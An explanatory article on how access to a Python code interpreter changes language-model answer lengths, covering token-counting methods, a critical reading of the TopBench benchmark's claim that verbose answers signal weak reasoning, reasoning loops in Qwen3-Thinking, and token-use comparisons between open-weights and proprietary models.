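# How access to a code interpreter changes the length of language-model answers, and what length says about reasoning

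## What response length measures and what a code interpreter changes

A language model's response length is the number of tokens it generates for one task. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. A code interpreter is a tool that runs code the model writes, usually in Python, and returns the output. Models often write less when they have a code interpreter than when they must do every calculation in words, and some researchers take the longer answers as a sign of weak reasoning. Whether answers get shorter depends on which tokens one counts, and judging whether the longer ones show weak reasoning requires knowing what the extra text was used for.

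### Tokens and chains of thought

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token of English text is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so 900 tokens are about 675 words. This is only approximate because capital letters, leading spaces and the choice of language all change the count, and two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. A small difference in token count between two companies' models may therefore reflect only how each splits text. Comparing one model with itself, with and without a tool, mostly avoids the problem.

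A model generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything in its context, the text available to it at that moment. Writing out intermediate steps can therefore help. For example, a model adding twenty numbers without a tool can write down each subtotal and use it to calculate the next. Researchers call this intermediate reasoning a chain of thought.

Some of the chain of thought may appear in the answer, but reasoning models also produce much of it out of the user's sight. OpenAI says the hidden part ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, and bills it as output.

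### How a model works with a code interpreter

In text-only mode, the model receives the question and writes until it has finished. In tool mode, it takes turns with a code interpreter. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop. Given a question x, the model writes some reasoning y₀ and code c₀, and the interpreter runs c₀ and returns an output o₀. The model then writes y₁ and c₁ with x, y₀, c₀ and o₀ in its context, and continues this way until it gives a final answer. The model writes every y and c but only reads the o's. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues keep this distinction when they fine-tune a model on worked examples, scoring it on the text and code and masking out the interpreter's output.

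In a simple example from *Code execution*, Google's documentation for the tool in its Gemini models, a user asks for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The model writes a short plan and a program that tests numbers for divisibility, collects 50 primes and adds them up. The interpreter returns the list and the total, 5,117, and the model ends with one sentence. Without the tool, it would have to find the primes and do 49 additions in text.

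OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes how a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it works. Google allows up to five new attempts after an error. Each retry adds the tokens the model generates and the error message it reads.

Models with access to a code interpreter also don't always use it. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude models run code for calculations with many steps or large numbers and answer simple arithmetic directly. An average length for "tool mode" can therefore include both tasks where the model ran code and tasks where it didn't.

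Running code to avoid arithmetic errors dates to 2022 and 2023. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues credit the approach to Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, whose models reasoned by writing a program and used an external interpreter for the calculation.

### Four ways to count

Reports of answer length mix up at least four quantities.

- The visible answer is the text that the user gets to read.
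- All generated tokens include hidden reasoning and code as well. This is response length proper.
- Tokens per turn are the generated tokens divided by the number of turns.
- Total tokens are everything the model generates plus everything it reads, including tool results and any context that it reads again.

The visible answer can be a tiny part of what a model generates. In the forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a user asked a model to say hello world and got a two-word reply. The usage record listed 214 generated tokens, 192 of them for reasoning. The other 22 covered the reply and probably formatting, because OpenAI's output count includes the invisible tokens that mark off messages and tool calls. A model that reaches its output limit while still reasoning returns no visible answer, and OpenAI warns that the user may still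 be charged.

In a hypothetical example, a question is 500 tokens long. In text-only mode, the model generates 900 tokens, the last 60 of which are the visible answer. In tool mode, it generates 270 tokens of reasoning and code, receives a 2,000-token result, and then generates a 60-token answer. The input to the second turn is the question, the model's first turn and the result, which total 500 + 270 + 2,000 = 2,770 tokens.

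| What one counts | Text-only mode | Tool mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible answer | 60 | 60 |
| All generated tokens | 900 | 270 + 60 = 330 |
| Generated tokens per turn | 900 | 330 ÷ 2 = 165 |
| Total tokens | 500 + 900 = 1,400 | 500 + 270 + 2,770 + 60 = 3,600 |

Four correct figures for the code interpreter's effect on response length are no change, a 63% reduction, an 82% reduction, and an increase to more than two and a half times the original length.

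The per-turn figure is the least informative of them, because it falls whenever a model splits the same writing over more turns. It is also easy to miscalculate, because Anthropic runs the code and returns the result to the model within a single request. One response can therefore contain several turns, and dividing by responses instead of turns gives a higher number.

The program's result accounts for 2,000 of the 2,200 extra total tokens. The other 200 are the net effect of generating 570 fewer tokens but processing 770 tokens of question and first-turn text a second time. If the program had printed a single number of 10 tokens, the total would have been 1,610, still above the text-only figure. With the 2,000-token result, tool mode would use fewer total tokens only if the text-only answer were longer than 3,100 tokens.

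The gap between tokens read and tokens generated widens with more turns. If a question has q tokens, each of k turns generates g tokens, and each result has r tokens, the model generates kg tokens in total and reads kq + (g + r)k(k − 1)/2. With q = 500, g = 100 and r = 400, the model generates 1,000 tokens over ten turns and reads 27,500.

Measurements on agents (models that carry out a task over many tool calls) fit this pattern. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software issues, and their setup included the full history in every new round. Input tokens, rather than output tokens, drove the cost.

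Total tokens are still a poor guide to cost, since providers charge much less for context they have already processed and cached. Even with that discount, Bai and colleagues found in a closer look at Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the eight models, that re-reading cached context was the largest cost in every phase of the work.

Providers' usage records do not settle which count a study has used, because companies count output differently. Google includes the result of running code. Output in the invented run would rise from 900 to 2,330 tokens under Google's rule, but fall to 330 if only what the model wrote were counted.

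Hidden reasoning also makes token counts hard to compare. Google's *Understand and count tokens* lists thinking tokens separately from output tokens, while OpenAI includes them in its output figure. In the forum post *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer reported a Gemini record with 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 tokens are presumably reasoning.

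Tools also add tokens to the input. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists the description of each tool, the calls and the results, plus a fixed instruction of 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 whenever a request offers it a tool. Of these, the invented example counts only the calls and the result, so it probably understates the total for tool mode.

### Three readings of a long answer

Suppose a study has counted properly and the generated tokens fall from 900 to 330. We still need to know what the other 570 were for. *TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of prediction questions about tables, draws on all three common explanations in a single paragraph.

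On the padding reading, the extra text doesn't help the model reach its answer. The model restates the question, announces what it is about to do, or gives its conclusion twice. If this is right, cutting the text should not reduce accuracy, with or without an interpreter, and a plain request for brevity should shorten the answer about as well as an interpreter does. A drop in accuracy after such a request would be evidence against the padding reading, but not decisive evidence, because a model told to be brief may drop a useful step and keep the preamble.

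The claim about weak reasoning rests on the compensation reading, in which a model writes more because it cannot calculate reliably or is unsure of its answer. It might redo a sum by a second method, give a wide range instead of a single figure, or justify a guess at length. If this reading is right, answers should be longer and contain more errors where the calculation is hard, and a code interpreter should reduce both length and errors. A model that is bad at arithmetic should also write more than a model that is better at it when both answer the same question.

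Even if all of that holds, it would show less about reasoning than people sometimes conclude. A model can choose the right method, set it up correctly and then make a mistake in the seventh subtraction. Its long answer is then evidence of poor arithmetic, but not necessarily of poor reasoning.

On the offloading reading, answers shorten because the same computation takes fewer tokens in code than in words. To sum the first 5,000 primes instead of the first 50, the model changes one number in the prime-number program, whereas an answer in words gets longer with every prime. The reduction in length should therefore grow with the amount of computation, even for a model that never makes arithmetic mistakes. For very small calculations, code should give no reduction or even lengthen the answer, since a program that adds 12 and 7 is longer than the written sum. Offloading alone does not determine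 whether accuracy changes, because the tool can remove arithmetic errors only if the model was making them in its written work.

Compensation and offloading are hard to tell apart because long calculations are usually also the ones that models get wrong. A chart of tokens saved against the size of the calculation would be consistent with either explanation. Tasks that a model always gets right without a tool would provide better evidence. On these tasks, offloading predicts a large saving if there is enough to compute, while compensation predicts a small one. The test is imperfect because a model may always be right only because it checks its work at length. Another test is to give the same computation to models of different arithmetical skill. If the models that are worse at arithmetic write more without the tool and save more with it, that is evidence for compensation.

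The readings can also all apply to different parts of one answer. In the invented example, say the 900 text-only tokens consist of 100 for a plan, 400 for the arithmetic, 250 for repeating the arithmetic out of doubt, 90 for restating the question and 60 for the answer. With the tool, the model keeps the plan and the answer and replaces everything else with 170 tokens of code. Of the 570 tokens saved, 230 are offloading (400 tokens of written arithmetic minus 170 of code), 250 are compensation that the model no longer needs, and 90 are padding that a request for brevity would have removed anyway. Average lengths alone would show the 570-token saving but not how much of it came from each source.

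## TopBench: answer lengths with and without Python

TopBench has 779 questions that a model can answer only by predicting something from a table, not by looking it up. Ji and colleagues, at Nanjing University, presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They mainly wanted to know whether language models notice that a question calls for a prediction. They also claim in an appendix that long answers are associated with weak reasoning, but the paper's scores give this claim little support.

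### The questions and the two modes

The questions draw on 35 tables from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle and cover healthcare, finance and everyday advice. In one example, a 51-year-old man describes himself and asks what medical insurance bill to expect this year. The table lists other people and their charges, but not him. The model has to work out which column the man is asking about, turn his description into features x′, and use the known pairs of features and outcomes (xᵢ, yᵢ) to estimate his outcome y′.

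There are four kinds of task:

- Single-point prediction (274 questions) asks for one unknown value, such as the man's bill.
- Decision making (186) asks which of several people or items will have the best outcome. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose candidates whose true values were close together, so that a rough guess would not be enough.
- Treatment effect analysis (105) asks how an outcome would change if, say, the man moved to another region and lost weight.
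- Ranking and filtering (214) asks for a file of the most promising candidates, usually from a list of 100 to 200.

Ji and colleagues tested nine models, none newer than 2025. In text-only mode, the prompt contains the question and the table as text. In tool mode, the model gets the question, the data file's name and its column names, and must use Python to read the file and answer within a limited number of rounds. The ranking and filtering task exists only in tool mode because it requires the model to produce a file, so 565 questions remain for comparing the two modes.

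### How the scoring works

A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct, reads each answer and extracts the prediction. When the prediction is a number, its accuracy is

(0.6 × S_point + 0.4 × S_iou) × P_width.

S_point is one minus the error as a fraction of the range of values in the table, with a minimum of zero. S_iou is the overlap between the model's range and a band one standard deviation wide, centred on the true value, divided by everything the two cover together. P_width is 1 for ranges up to two standard deviations wide and shrinks exponentially for wider ones.

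The formula gives a narrow range little credit for overlap even if it is in the right place, so a model can score better by giving a wider range of about one standard deviation. The compensation reading treats wide ranges as a symptom of uncertainty, but this formula rewards them up to a point.

Decision-making and treatment-effect questions each get two scores. One records whether the model chose the right candidate or the right direction of change. The other measures the accuracy of the estimates behind that choice, and is zero if the model gives no estimates. In another insurance question, a user asks which of three 18-year-olds will have the lowest costs. Their true charges are $1,720, $1,726 and $1,728. A model that uses body mass index (BMI) to rank them correctly but gives no dollar amounts gets full marks for the decision and none for accuracy.

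The judge also gives each answer a logic score from 0 to 5, which Ji and colleagues rescale to a range of 0 to 1. The judge marks answers down for contradicting themselves, arguing in a circle or attributing an outcome to something irrelevant, such as an ID number.

The extraction seems reliable, since human annotators agreed with the judge on 71 of the 72 cases they checked. The logic score calls for more caution, partly because the judge is also one of the nine models being tested. Answer length may also affect its scores. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested as judges favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones. That paper tested no DeepSeek models as judges, so this judge's length bias, if any, is unknown. Ji and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a second judge, and it agreed with the first on 95.1% of the answers with logic scores below 0.4. This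 supports the low scores, but most models average far above 0.4, and a mild preference for length could still affect those higher scores.

### The claim about length

Ji and colleagues plot each model's average response length, including reasoning text and code, in text-only mode and with Python. In text-only mode, Qwen3-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2 (probably the Instruct version) write the longest responses. Their responses also shorten the most with Python, becoming closer to GPT-5.2's more concise style.

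Ji and colleagues conclude that wordier answers often contain worse reasoning. They argue that the two wordy models cannot do precise arithmetic without a tool, so they write long chains of reasoning to justify rough estimates. Ji and colleagues call this "hallucination by verbosity". With Python, the models can do the calculation in code, so the paper describes tool access as a "regularizer", a term borrowed from model training, where it means a technique that keeps a model from becoming needlessly complex.

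Ji and colleagues report the lengths only as averages in a bar chart, and they give no correlation between length and any score. The most useful correlation would be across answers from the same model, since two models can differ in length just because their makers trained them to write in different styles.

Averages can also mislead because answer lengths are often very skewed. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026), Qwen3-Next averaged 11,886 output tokens per question, counted over all turns, when writing code on one dataset. The median was 7,496, and the longest conversation reached 64,730. A tall bar for Qwen3-Instruct could likewise mean that most of its answers are long or that a few are extremely long.

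The chart's caption does not specify whether GPT-5.2's total includes hidden reasoning. If the total excludes it, the model looks more concise than it is. The caption also does not specify whether the tool-mode averages include the 214 ranking questions, which have no text-only counterpart.

### Do the wordy models reason worse?

The paper's main results allow a rough check. Each cell below gives the text-only score, then the tool-mode score. "Direction" is the share of treatment-effect questions on which the model correctly predicted which way the outcome would move.

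| Model | Single prediction, accuracy | Single prediction, logic | Treatment effect, accuracy | Treatment effect, direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 (concise) | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.46 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct (wordy) | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Instruct (wordy) | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.76 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.53 |

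GPT-5.2 does not get the best text-only scores, although it should if long answers were a sign of weak reasoning. Ji and colleagues report eight text-only scores per model. GPT-5.2 trails DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct on six of them and ties on the other two, and it trails Qwen3-Instruct on five.

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. If each of the 274 single predictions were simply right or wrong, a score of 0.57 would have a standard error of about 0.03. Ji and colleagues report two sets of text-only scores that used the same rule for cutting oversized tables, yet single-prediction scores for the same model differ by up to 0.04 between them, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's decision score differs by 0.10. Using GPT-5.2 as the judge instead lowered the average score for the same text-only single predictions by 0.08. It is safest to call the three models roughly tied, but even a tie counts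 somewhat against the claim that the wordy ones reason worse.

Gemini 3 Flash is probably the best evidence for the claim. Ji and colleagues describe proprietary models as more concise, and Gemini 3 Flash, which is proprietary, has the best text-only accuracy on all three tasks, including 0.65 on single predictions. But conciseness doesn't predict much about accuracy, since GPT-5.2, also proprietary, is at or near the bottom of the four general-purpose models.

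The logic scores are even less helpful because every text-only score for these four models lies between 0.72 and 0.78. The judge saw almost no difference in logic that answer length could explain.

GPT-5.2's 0.18 on treatment-effect accuracy may partly reflect answers that scored zero because they gave a direction without any numbers. Those zeros would come from brevity rather than bad arithmetic. The direction score doesn't require numbers, and it rose from 0.51 to 0.65 with Python, or about 15 more correct answers out of 105. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to offloading complex arithmetic. The gain is probably real, although 105 questions is a small sample.

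This counts against the compensation reading, which predicts that the models with the most excess text will gain the most accuracy from a code interpreter, because the concise model gained the most. DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct's scores in the table barely changed, though its decision-making accuracy rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Qwen3-Instruct's answers got shorter and worse, with its single-prediction logic score falling by about a third, so Python removed more than unnecessary text from them.

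Ji and colleagues looked at Qwen3-Instruct's code to explain its decline and found that it often searched for a matching record or took a simple average instead of making a prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct, by contrast, trained a statistical model in more than 60% of cases. Qwen3-Instruct could write the code but had misunderstood the question. When Ji and colleagues told the models which column to predict, what type of task it was and what the features meant, Qwen3-Instruct's single-prediction accuracy in tool mode rose from 0.43 to 0.56, close to the 0.57 it had reached in text-only mode without the hints.

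The misunderstanding may also explain some of the drop in length. Filtering a table takes a line or two of code, while preparing data and training a predictor takes many more, so Qwen3-Instruct may seem more efficient than it is because it skips the hard part of the task.

The offloading reading fits the results a little better, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct wrote less with Python and kept its accuracy on most measures. But that reading assumes that the same computation moves from words into code, whereas the two answer lengths in TopBench come from different methods. A model without Python typically guesses from a few similar rows, while a model with Python might train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. No model would work through that in prose.

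DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct's accuracy held steady even though its answers became much shorter, which would also fit the reading that the lost text was padding. Asking the models to be brief in text-only mode would have helped to separate padding from offloading, but Ji and colleagues did not try it.

Accuracy on TopBench is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. Ji and colleagues gave an ensemble of statistical predictors the correct target column and features, so it did not have to interpret the question. It scored 0.76 on single predictions, compared with 0.66 for the best language model using Python. Some of the remaining error presumably comes from noise in the data, which better arithmetic or reasoning would not remove.

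### What else differs between the modes

The comparison does not isolate the effect of Python, because the model also receives the table in text-only mode but only the column names in tool mode.

The median table has 2,968 rows and the largest has almost 6.8 million. For 136 of the 565 questions (24%), the table was too big for a prompt, so Ji and colleagues kept only the header and a random selection of rows. A model in text-only mode may therefore be working from a small sample of data that it could read in full with Python.

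This seems to have had less effect on accuracy than one might expect. Ji and colleagues found that, on the affected single-prediction questions, DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct scored 0.63 with randomly selected rows, 0.56 with the first rows and 0.65 with rows sampled evenly through the table. Over all single predictions, its score stayed between 0.57 and 0.59. All three methods leave rows out, so the experiment shows only that the choice of which rows to keep matters little overall.

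The table's location could have a larger effect on answer length. A model with hundreds of rows in its prompt can copy them out and compare them one by one, while a model given only column names has no rows to copy until its code prints some. Moving the table out of the prompt could therefore shorten answers even if the model did no calculation in Python.

It could also change accuracy, because language models read tables unreliably. *SleuthBench* (2026), another data-analysis benchmark, keeps the table out of the prompt and gives models only a Python tool, on the grounds that they struggle even to look up a cell or retrieve a row. When a model does worse in TopBench's text-only mode, it may have misread the table rather than miscalculated.

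The prompts also differ. Tool mode requires code, so a model cannot choose to answer an easy question in words. It also limits the number of rounds, which might encourage a model to wrap up. The text-only prompt contains neither instruction. A fairer test would show the model the same rows in both modes and make Python optional in one. A version in which the tool can fetch rows but not calculate would also help.

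*Net-Reason* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a different set-up, produced the opposite result on length. It has 503 questions about tables from documents on telecommunications networks, and the relevant table is supplied with each question. Six models answered both directly and in a Python loop, and the loop used 1.5 to 16 times as many tokens as answering directly.

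Python's effect on accuracy depended on the model. With Python-based pipelines, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.64 to 0.73, while gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.75 to 0.42. Belkhiter and colleagues saw the largest gains on questions that combined several cells or rows, and the smallest on simple extraction, where direct answers were already good. Giving a model Python and a table evidently does not always shorten its answers.

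### The insurance estimate

Ji and colleagues print DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct's answers about a 51-year-old man in both modes. He lives in the southwestern United States, has a BMI of 39.7 and one child, and doesn't smoke. His true charge was $9,391.

In text-only mode, the model estimated $9,630 to $10,000. The midpoint is $424 too high, an error of 4.5%. The printed answer is about 225 words long, and they divide up roughly as follows:

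- 40 words repeat the man's details and give the estimate.
- 85 words list five factors that affect premiums, such as age and smoking.
- 100 words consist of a disclaimer and advice to get official quotes, compare plans and talk to his doctor.

The answer contains no calculation. It lists age and BMI as factors that raise premiums but doesn't give the size of either effect, so no one could derive $9,630 from the list. Only one sentence refers to evidence from the table, saying that similar people in the southwest have charges in this range. Ji and colleagues infer that the model found similar rows and used their charges as a guide, though the answer doesn't show those steps.

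This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a long chain of reasoning makes up for poor arithmetic. The 85 words on risk factors could arguably be there to make a guess look better founded, which would fit the compensation reading. The 100 words of disclaimer and advice look more like padding, at least on a benchmark where the answer should be a number, though a man worried about his insurance bill might find some of the advice useful.

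In tool mode, the model fitted a linear regression, which estimates a fixed dollar effect for each feature and adds them up. It predicted $13,500 to $14,000. The midpoint is $4,359 too high, an error of 46%. Ji and colleagues attribute the error to the simple method, which misses interactions between features such as BMI and age.

The answer with Python looks more rigorous. It estimates that each additional year of age adds $255 to the bill, each BMI point $330 and each child $519. It also reports that similar men had charges of $8,068 to $11,576. That range contains the true figure, and its midpoint is almost the same as that of the text-only estimate. The range would have been a good answer, but the model used the regression instead, explaining that the man's exact age and BMI made his bill higher.

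Excluding code, the tool-mode answer is about 125 words long, 100 fewer than the text-only answer. The difference matches the length of the disclaimer and advice, which the tool-mode answer omits. In this case at least, that omission explains the shorter prose, since the text-only answer had no written arithmetic for Python to replace.

TopBench's formula barely reflects the difference in quality. The few rows printed with the example include charges from $1,254 to $58,571, so the full table's range is at least $57,317. If we take the midpoint of each estimate as the prediction, the text-only answer gets a point score of at least 0.99 and the tool-mode answer at least 0.92. The tool-mode answer's error of more than $4,000 would matter a great deal to someone budgeting for a $9,391 bill, but it lowers this part of the score by at most 0.08.

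For the question about the three 18-year-olds, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct chose the right person in both modes. In text-only mode it assumed that a lower BMI meant lower costs, and in tool mode it fitted another linear regression. The regression's estimates, from $2,211 to $2,315, were all around 30% too high, but they put the three people in the right order. Using Python also produced the dollar amounts that the accuracy score requires.

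### Search loops in Qwen3-Thinking

Qwen3-Thinking, a version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering, is the clearest example of length as a sign of failure. Ji and colleagues found that in text-only mode it got stuck in repetitive loops in more than half of cases, using up its context window.

In its response to the insurance question, for example, the model searches the table for the man's own record, assuming it must be there. It rejects one row because the person smokes, another because he lives in a different region and another because he has no children. At one point it mentions a 51-year-old non-smoker in the southwest with a BMI of 39.7, no children and a charge of $10,714. That charge would have been a decent estimate, only 14% too high. But the model keeps looking for an exact match, returns to rows it has already rejected, and never answers.

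*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern. Loops of repeated statements tend to start when a model cannot find a solution and keeps retrying. The ideas begin to repeat before the wording does. On 700 puzzles and calculations designed to provoke loops, Qwen3-32B looped 31% of the time, but it never looped on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. Claude Opus 4.1 in its thinking mode looped on 5% of the 700. A search for a record that does not exist seems likely to leave a model stuck in the same way, because no amount of checking can complete it.

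*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. Suppose there are n kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In the training data, the correct step follows with probability 1 − p, and an easy step that makes no progress follows with probability p. A model that cannot tell the situations apart has to give each of the n correct steps a probability of (1 − p)/n, but the easy step still gets probability p because it is the same in every situation.

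With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each useful step has a probability of 0.14 and the easy step has a probability of 0.3. A model that always picks the most likely step will repeatedly choose the easy one, even though 70% of the steps in the training data were useful. In TopBench, checking one more row could be the easy step, and deciding how to estimate the charge could be the hard one.

How often this produces a loop depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Pipis and colleagues found that all the open reasoning models they tested looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. Most models also looped more on harder problems. At temperature zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of hard contest problems and 13% of easy ones. Qwen3-Thinking's loop rate in TopBench may therefore reflect its settings as well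 as its reasoning.

The loops seem to have lowered Qwen3-Thinking's scores. In text-only mode, it got 0.44 on single predictions and 0.52 on logic, compared with 0.57 and 0.76 for Qwen3-Instruct. If half of its single-prediction answers had looped and scored zero, the other half would have needed to average 0.88, far above the best text-only score of 0.65. So either loops were rarer on these questions or many of them still ended in a usable prediction. Ji and colleagues note that the model sometimes ended a loop by inventing a matching record, and an invented charge can still be close to the true one.

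With Python, Qwen3-Thinking's single-prediction accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.57 and its logic score from 0.52 to 0.67. It also chose the right candidate in 57% of decision-making questions, up from 39%. Qwen3-Instruct did worse with Python on all three measures. Each version's single-prediction accuracy with Python was almost the same as the other's without it.

Python probably helps because it shortens searches that find nothing. One line of code can look for a 51-year-old man with the right BMI, region, smoking status and number of children, and an empty result shows that no such record exists. The model is offloading a search rather than arithmetic. However, tool mode also takes the table out of the prompt, so the model no longer has thousands of rows to read through one at a time. That change alone might have prevented many of the loops.

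## Do open-weights models write more than proprietary ones?

In TopBench, the wordiest models had open weights, which means anyone can download their trained parameters. The proprietary models, which are available only through their makers' services, wrote less. Other measurements mostly agree but also show large differences within each group. The gap between the groups is widest on questions that need no calculation, so weak arithmetic is unlikely to be its main cause.

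### Nous Research's comparison

In August 2025, the AI company Nous Research published *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a guest article by cpldcpu that directly tested whether open-weights models write more than proprietary ones. Because many companies hide their models' reasoning, the article counted the output tokens that each company bills for, which normally include the hidden part. It also divided the number of visible characters by the number of billed tokens to estimate how much of the reasoning each company reveals.

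| Models | Visible characters per billed token | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weights models | 3 to 3.4 | All the reasoning is visible |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | Most of it is visible |
| Gemini models | About 1 | A condensed version replaces it |
| OpenAI's and other Claude models | 0.3 | A short summary replaces it |

Someone who counted only visible text would therefore underestimate the output of OpenAI's models about tenfold, a possible problem with TopBench's figure for GPT-5.2.

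Each model answered 19 questions five times, at high reasoning effort where the model had that setting. Five were trivia questions, such as the capital of Australia. Six were problems from or based on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and eight were logic puzzles. For each question, Nous Research compared a model's token count with that of the proprietary models that used the fewest tokens. Open-weights models used about three times as many tokens on trivia and less than twice as many on mathematics and logic. These ratios probably overstate the difference between typical models, because the baseline is the lowest proprietary token counts rather than the average.

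Every model got the trivia right, so the extra tokens did not make up for any lack of knowledge. When asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave the answer, double-checked it, speculated about whether the question was for a school assignment and considered adding that Brazil is in the southern hemisphere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b repeated the question and answered it. The longer response fits well with the view that the extra length is padding. A code interpreter could not have shortened it, because the question required no calculation.

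Nearly all the models also solved the mathematics problems. In one, the numbers of apples on six trees form an arithmetic sequence, the largest number is double the smallest, and the total is 990. If the smallest number is a and the difference between neighbors is d, then a + 5d = 2a, so a = 5d. The six numbers are 5d, 6d, 7d, 8d, 9d and 10d. They add up to 45d, so d is 22 and the largest number is 220.

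DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on this problem and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning used clipped phrases and little formatting, and checked the result briefly. DeepSeek's reasoning continued for more than 30 lines after it reached the correct answer, 220. The compensation reading predicts such repeated checking from an unsure model, but gpt-oss-120b got the same calculation right in a much shorter response.

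Both of these models have open weights, despite the almost twelvefold difference between them. On trivia, gpt-oss-120b used the fewest tokens of any model. Nvidia's open-weights Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B used fewer than most proprietary models on mathematics. Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times the baseline on trivia and about three times on mathematics. The order also changed with the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini needed only a third as many tokens as other commercial models on mathematics, but had no such advantage on logic puzzles.

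In the study, length and errors rose together only on the logic puzzles. All the models solved the best-known versions with relatively little reasoning. When Nous Research altered the puzzles, the models wrote more and many failed. Their longest reasoning was on a bridge-crossing puzzle with no solution. These are differences between questions, so they don't imply that a model reasons worse than another if it writes more on the same question.

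### Token counts in late 2026

Nineteen questions is a small sample, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes more recent figures. It reports how many output tokens each model generates on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The figures below are from its pages *GPT-6 Astra*, *Claude Fable 5.1*, *GLM-5.3* and *Kimi K3*. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons.

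| Model | Weights | Effort | Output tokens | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | Max | 54.3 million | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | High | 25.6 million | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | Medium | 18.2 million | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | Low | 10.3 million | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Proprietary | Probably max | 110 million | 50 |
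| GLM-5.3 | Open | Max | 135 million | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Low | 32.1 million | 17 |

OpenAI and Moonshot have since released successors to GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain than the others because Fable 5.1's figures may come from a different version of the index.

The open-weights models wrote more than GPT-6 Astra at matching settings. GLM-5.3 generated 2.5 times as many tokens at maximum effort, and Kimi K3 generated 3.1 times as many at low effort. But Fable 5.1, which is also proprietary, generated twice as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra, only about a fifth fewer than GLM-5.3. The gap between open-weights and proprietary models would look small if Fable 5.1 were the proprietary example.

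Medians are less sensitive to the choice of example. Artificial Analysis gives a median of 104 million tokens for large open-weights models and 65.4 million for models in GPT-6 Astra's price class, a ratio of 1.6. The second group also includes open-weights models, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are both expensive enough to belong to it. If open-weights models do write more, including them raises the second median and makes the gap look smaller. The groups also differ in other ways, such as model size, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

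Effort settings can affect output length more than whether a model's weights are open. GPT-6 Astra generated over five times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5's output varied about eightfold between its lowest and highest settings on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. With GLM-5.3 at maximum effort and GPT-6 Astra at its default, medium, GLM-5.3 would appear to write 7.4 times as many tokens instead of 2.5 times. With Kimi K3 at low effort and GPT-6 Astra at maximum, the proprietary model would write more.

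These figures also show why we can learn little about reasoning by comparing answer lengths across models. Kimi K3 at low effort and GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort generated almost the same number of tokens but scored 17 and 55 respectively. GLM-5.3 wrote far more than GPT-6 Astra and scored much lower, but GPT-6 Astra's own score rose from 43 to 57 as it wrote more. Its gains diminished, and going from high to extra-high effort produced 26% more tokens without raising its score.

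### Differences among open-weights models

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models' stated reasoning matches their answers, reports average response lengths for twelve open-weights models on seven tasks. The table shows nine of the models on two tasks, writing code and judging whether a table supports a claim. The lengths are in tokens and include the reasoning. Models whose names begin with "R1" are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1.

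| Model | Code generation | Table reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,207 | 514 |
| Magistral-Small | 4,413 | 420 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 5,017 | 1,040 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5,368 | 570 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6,344 | 139 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7,225 | 727 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8,845 | 955 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12,288 | 1,214 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 13,403 | 697 |

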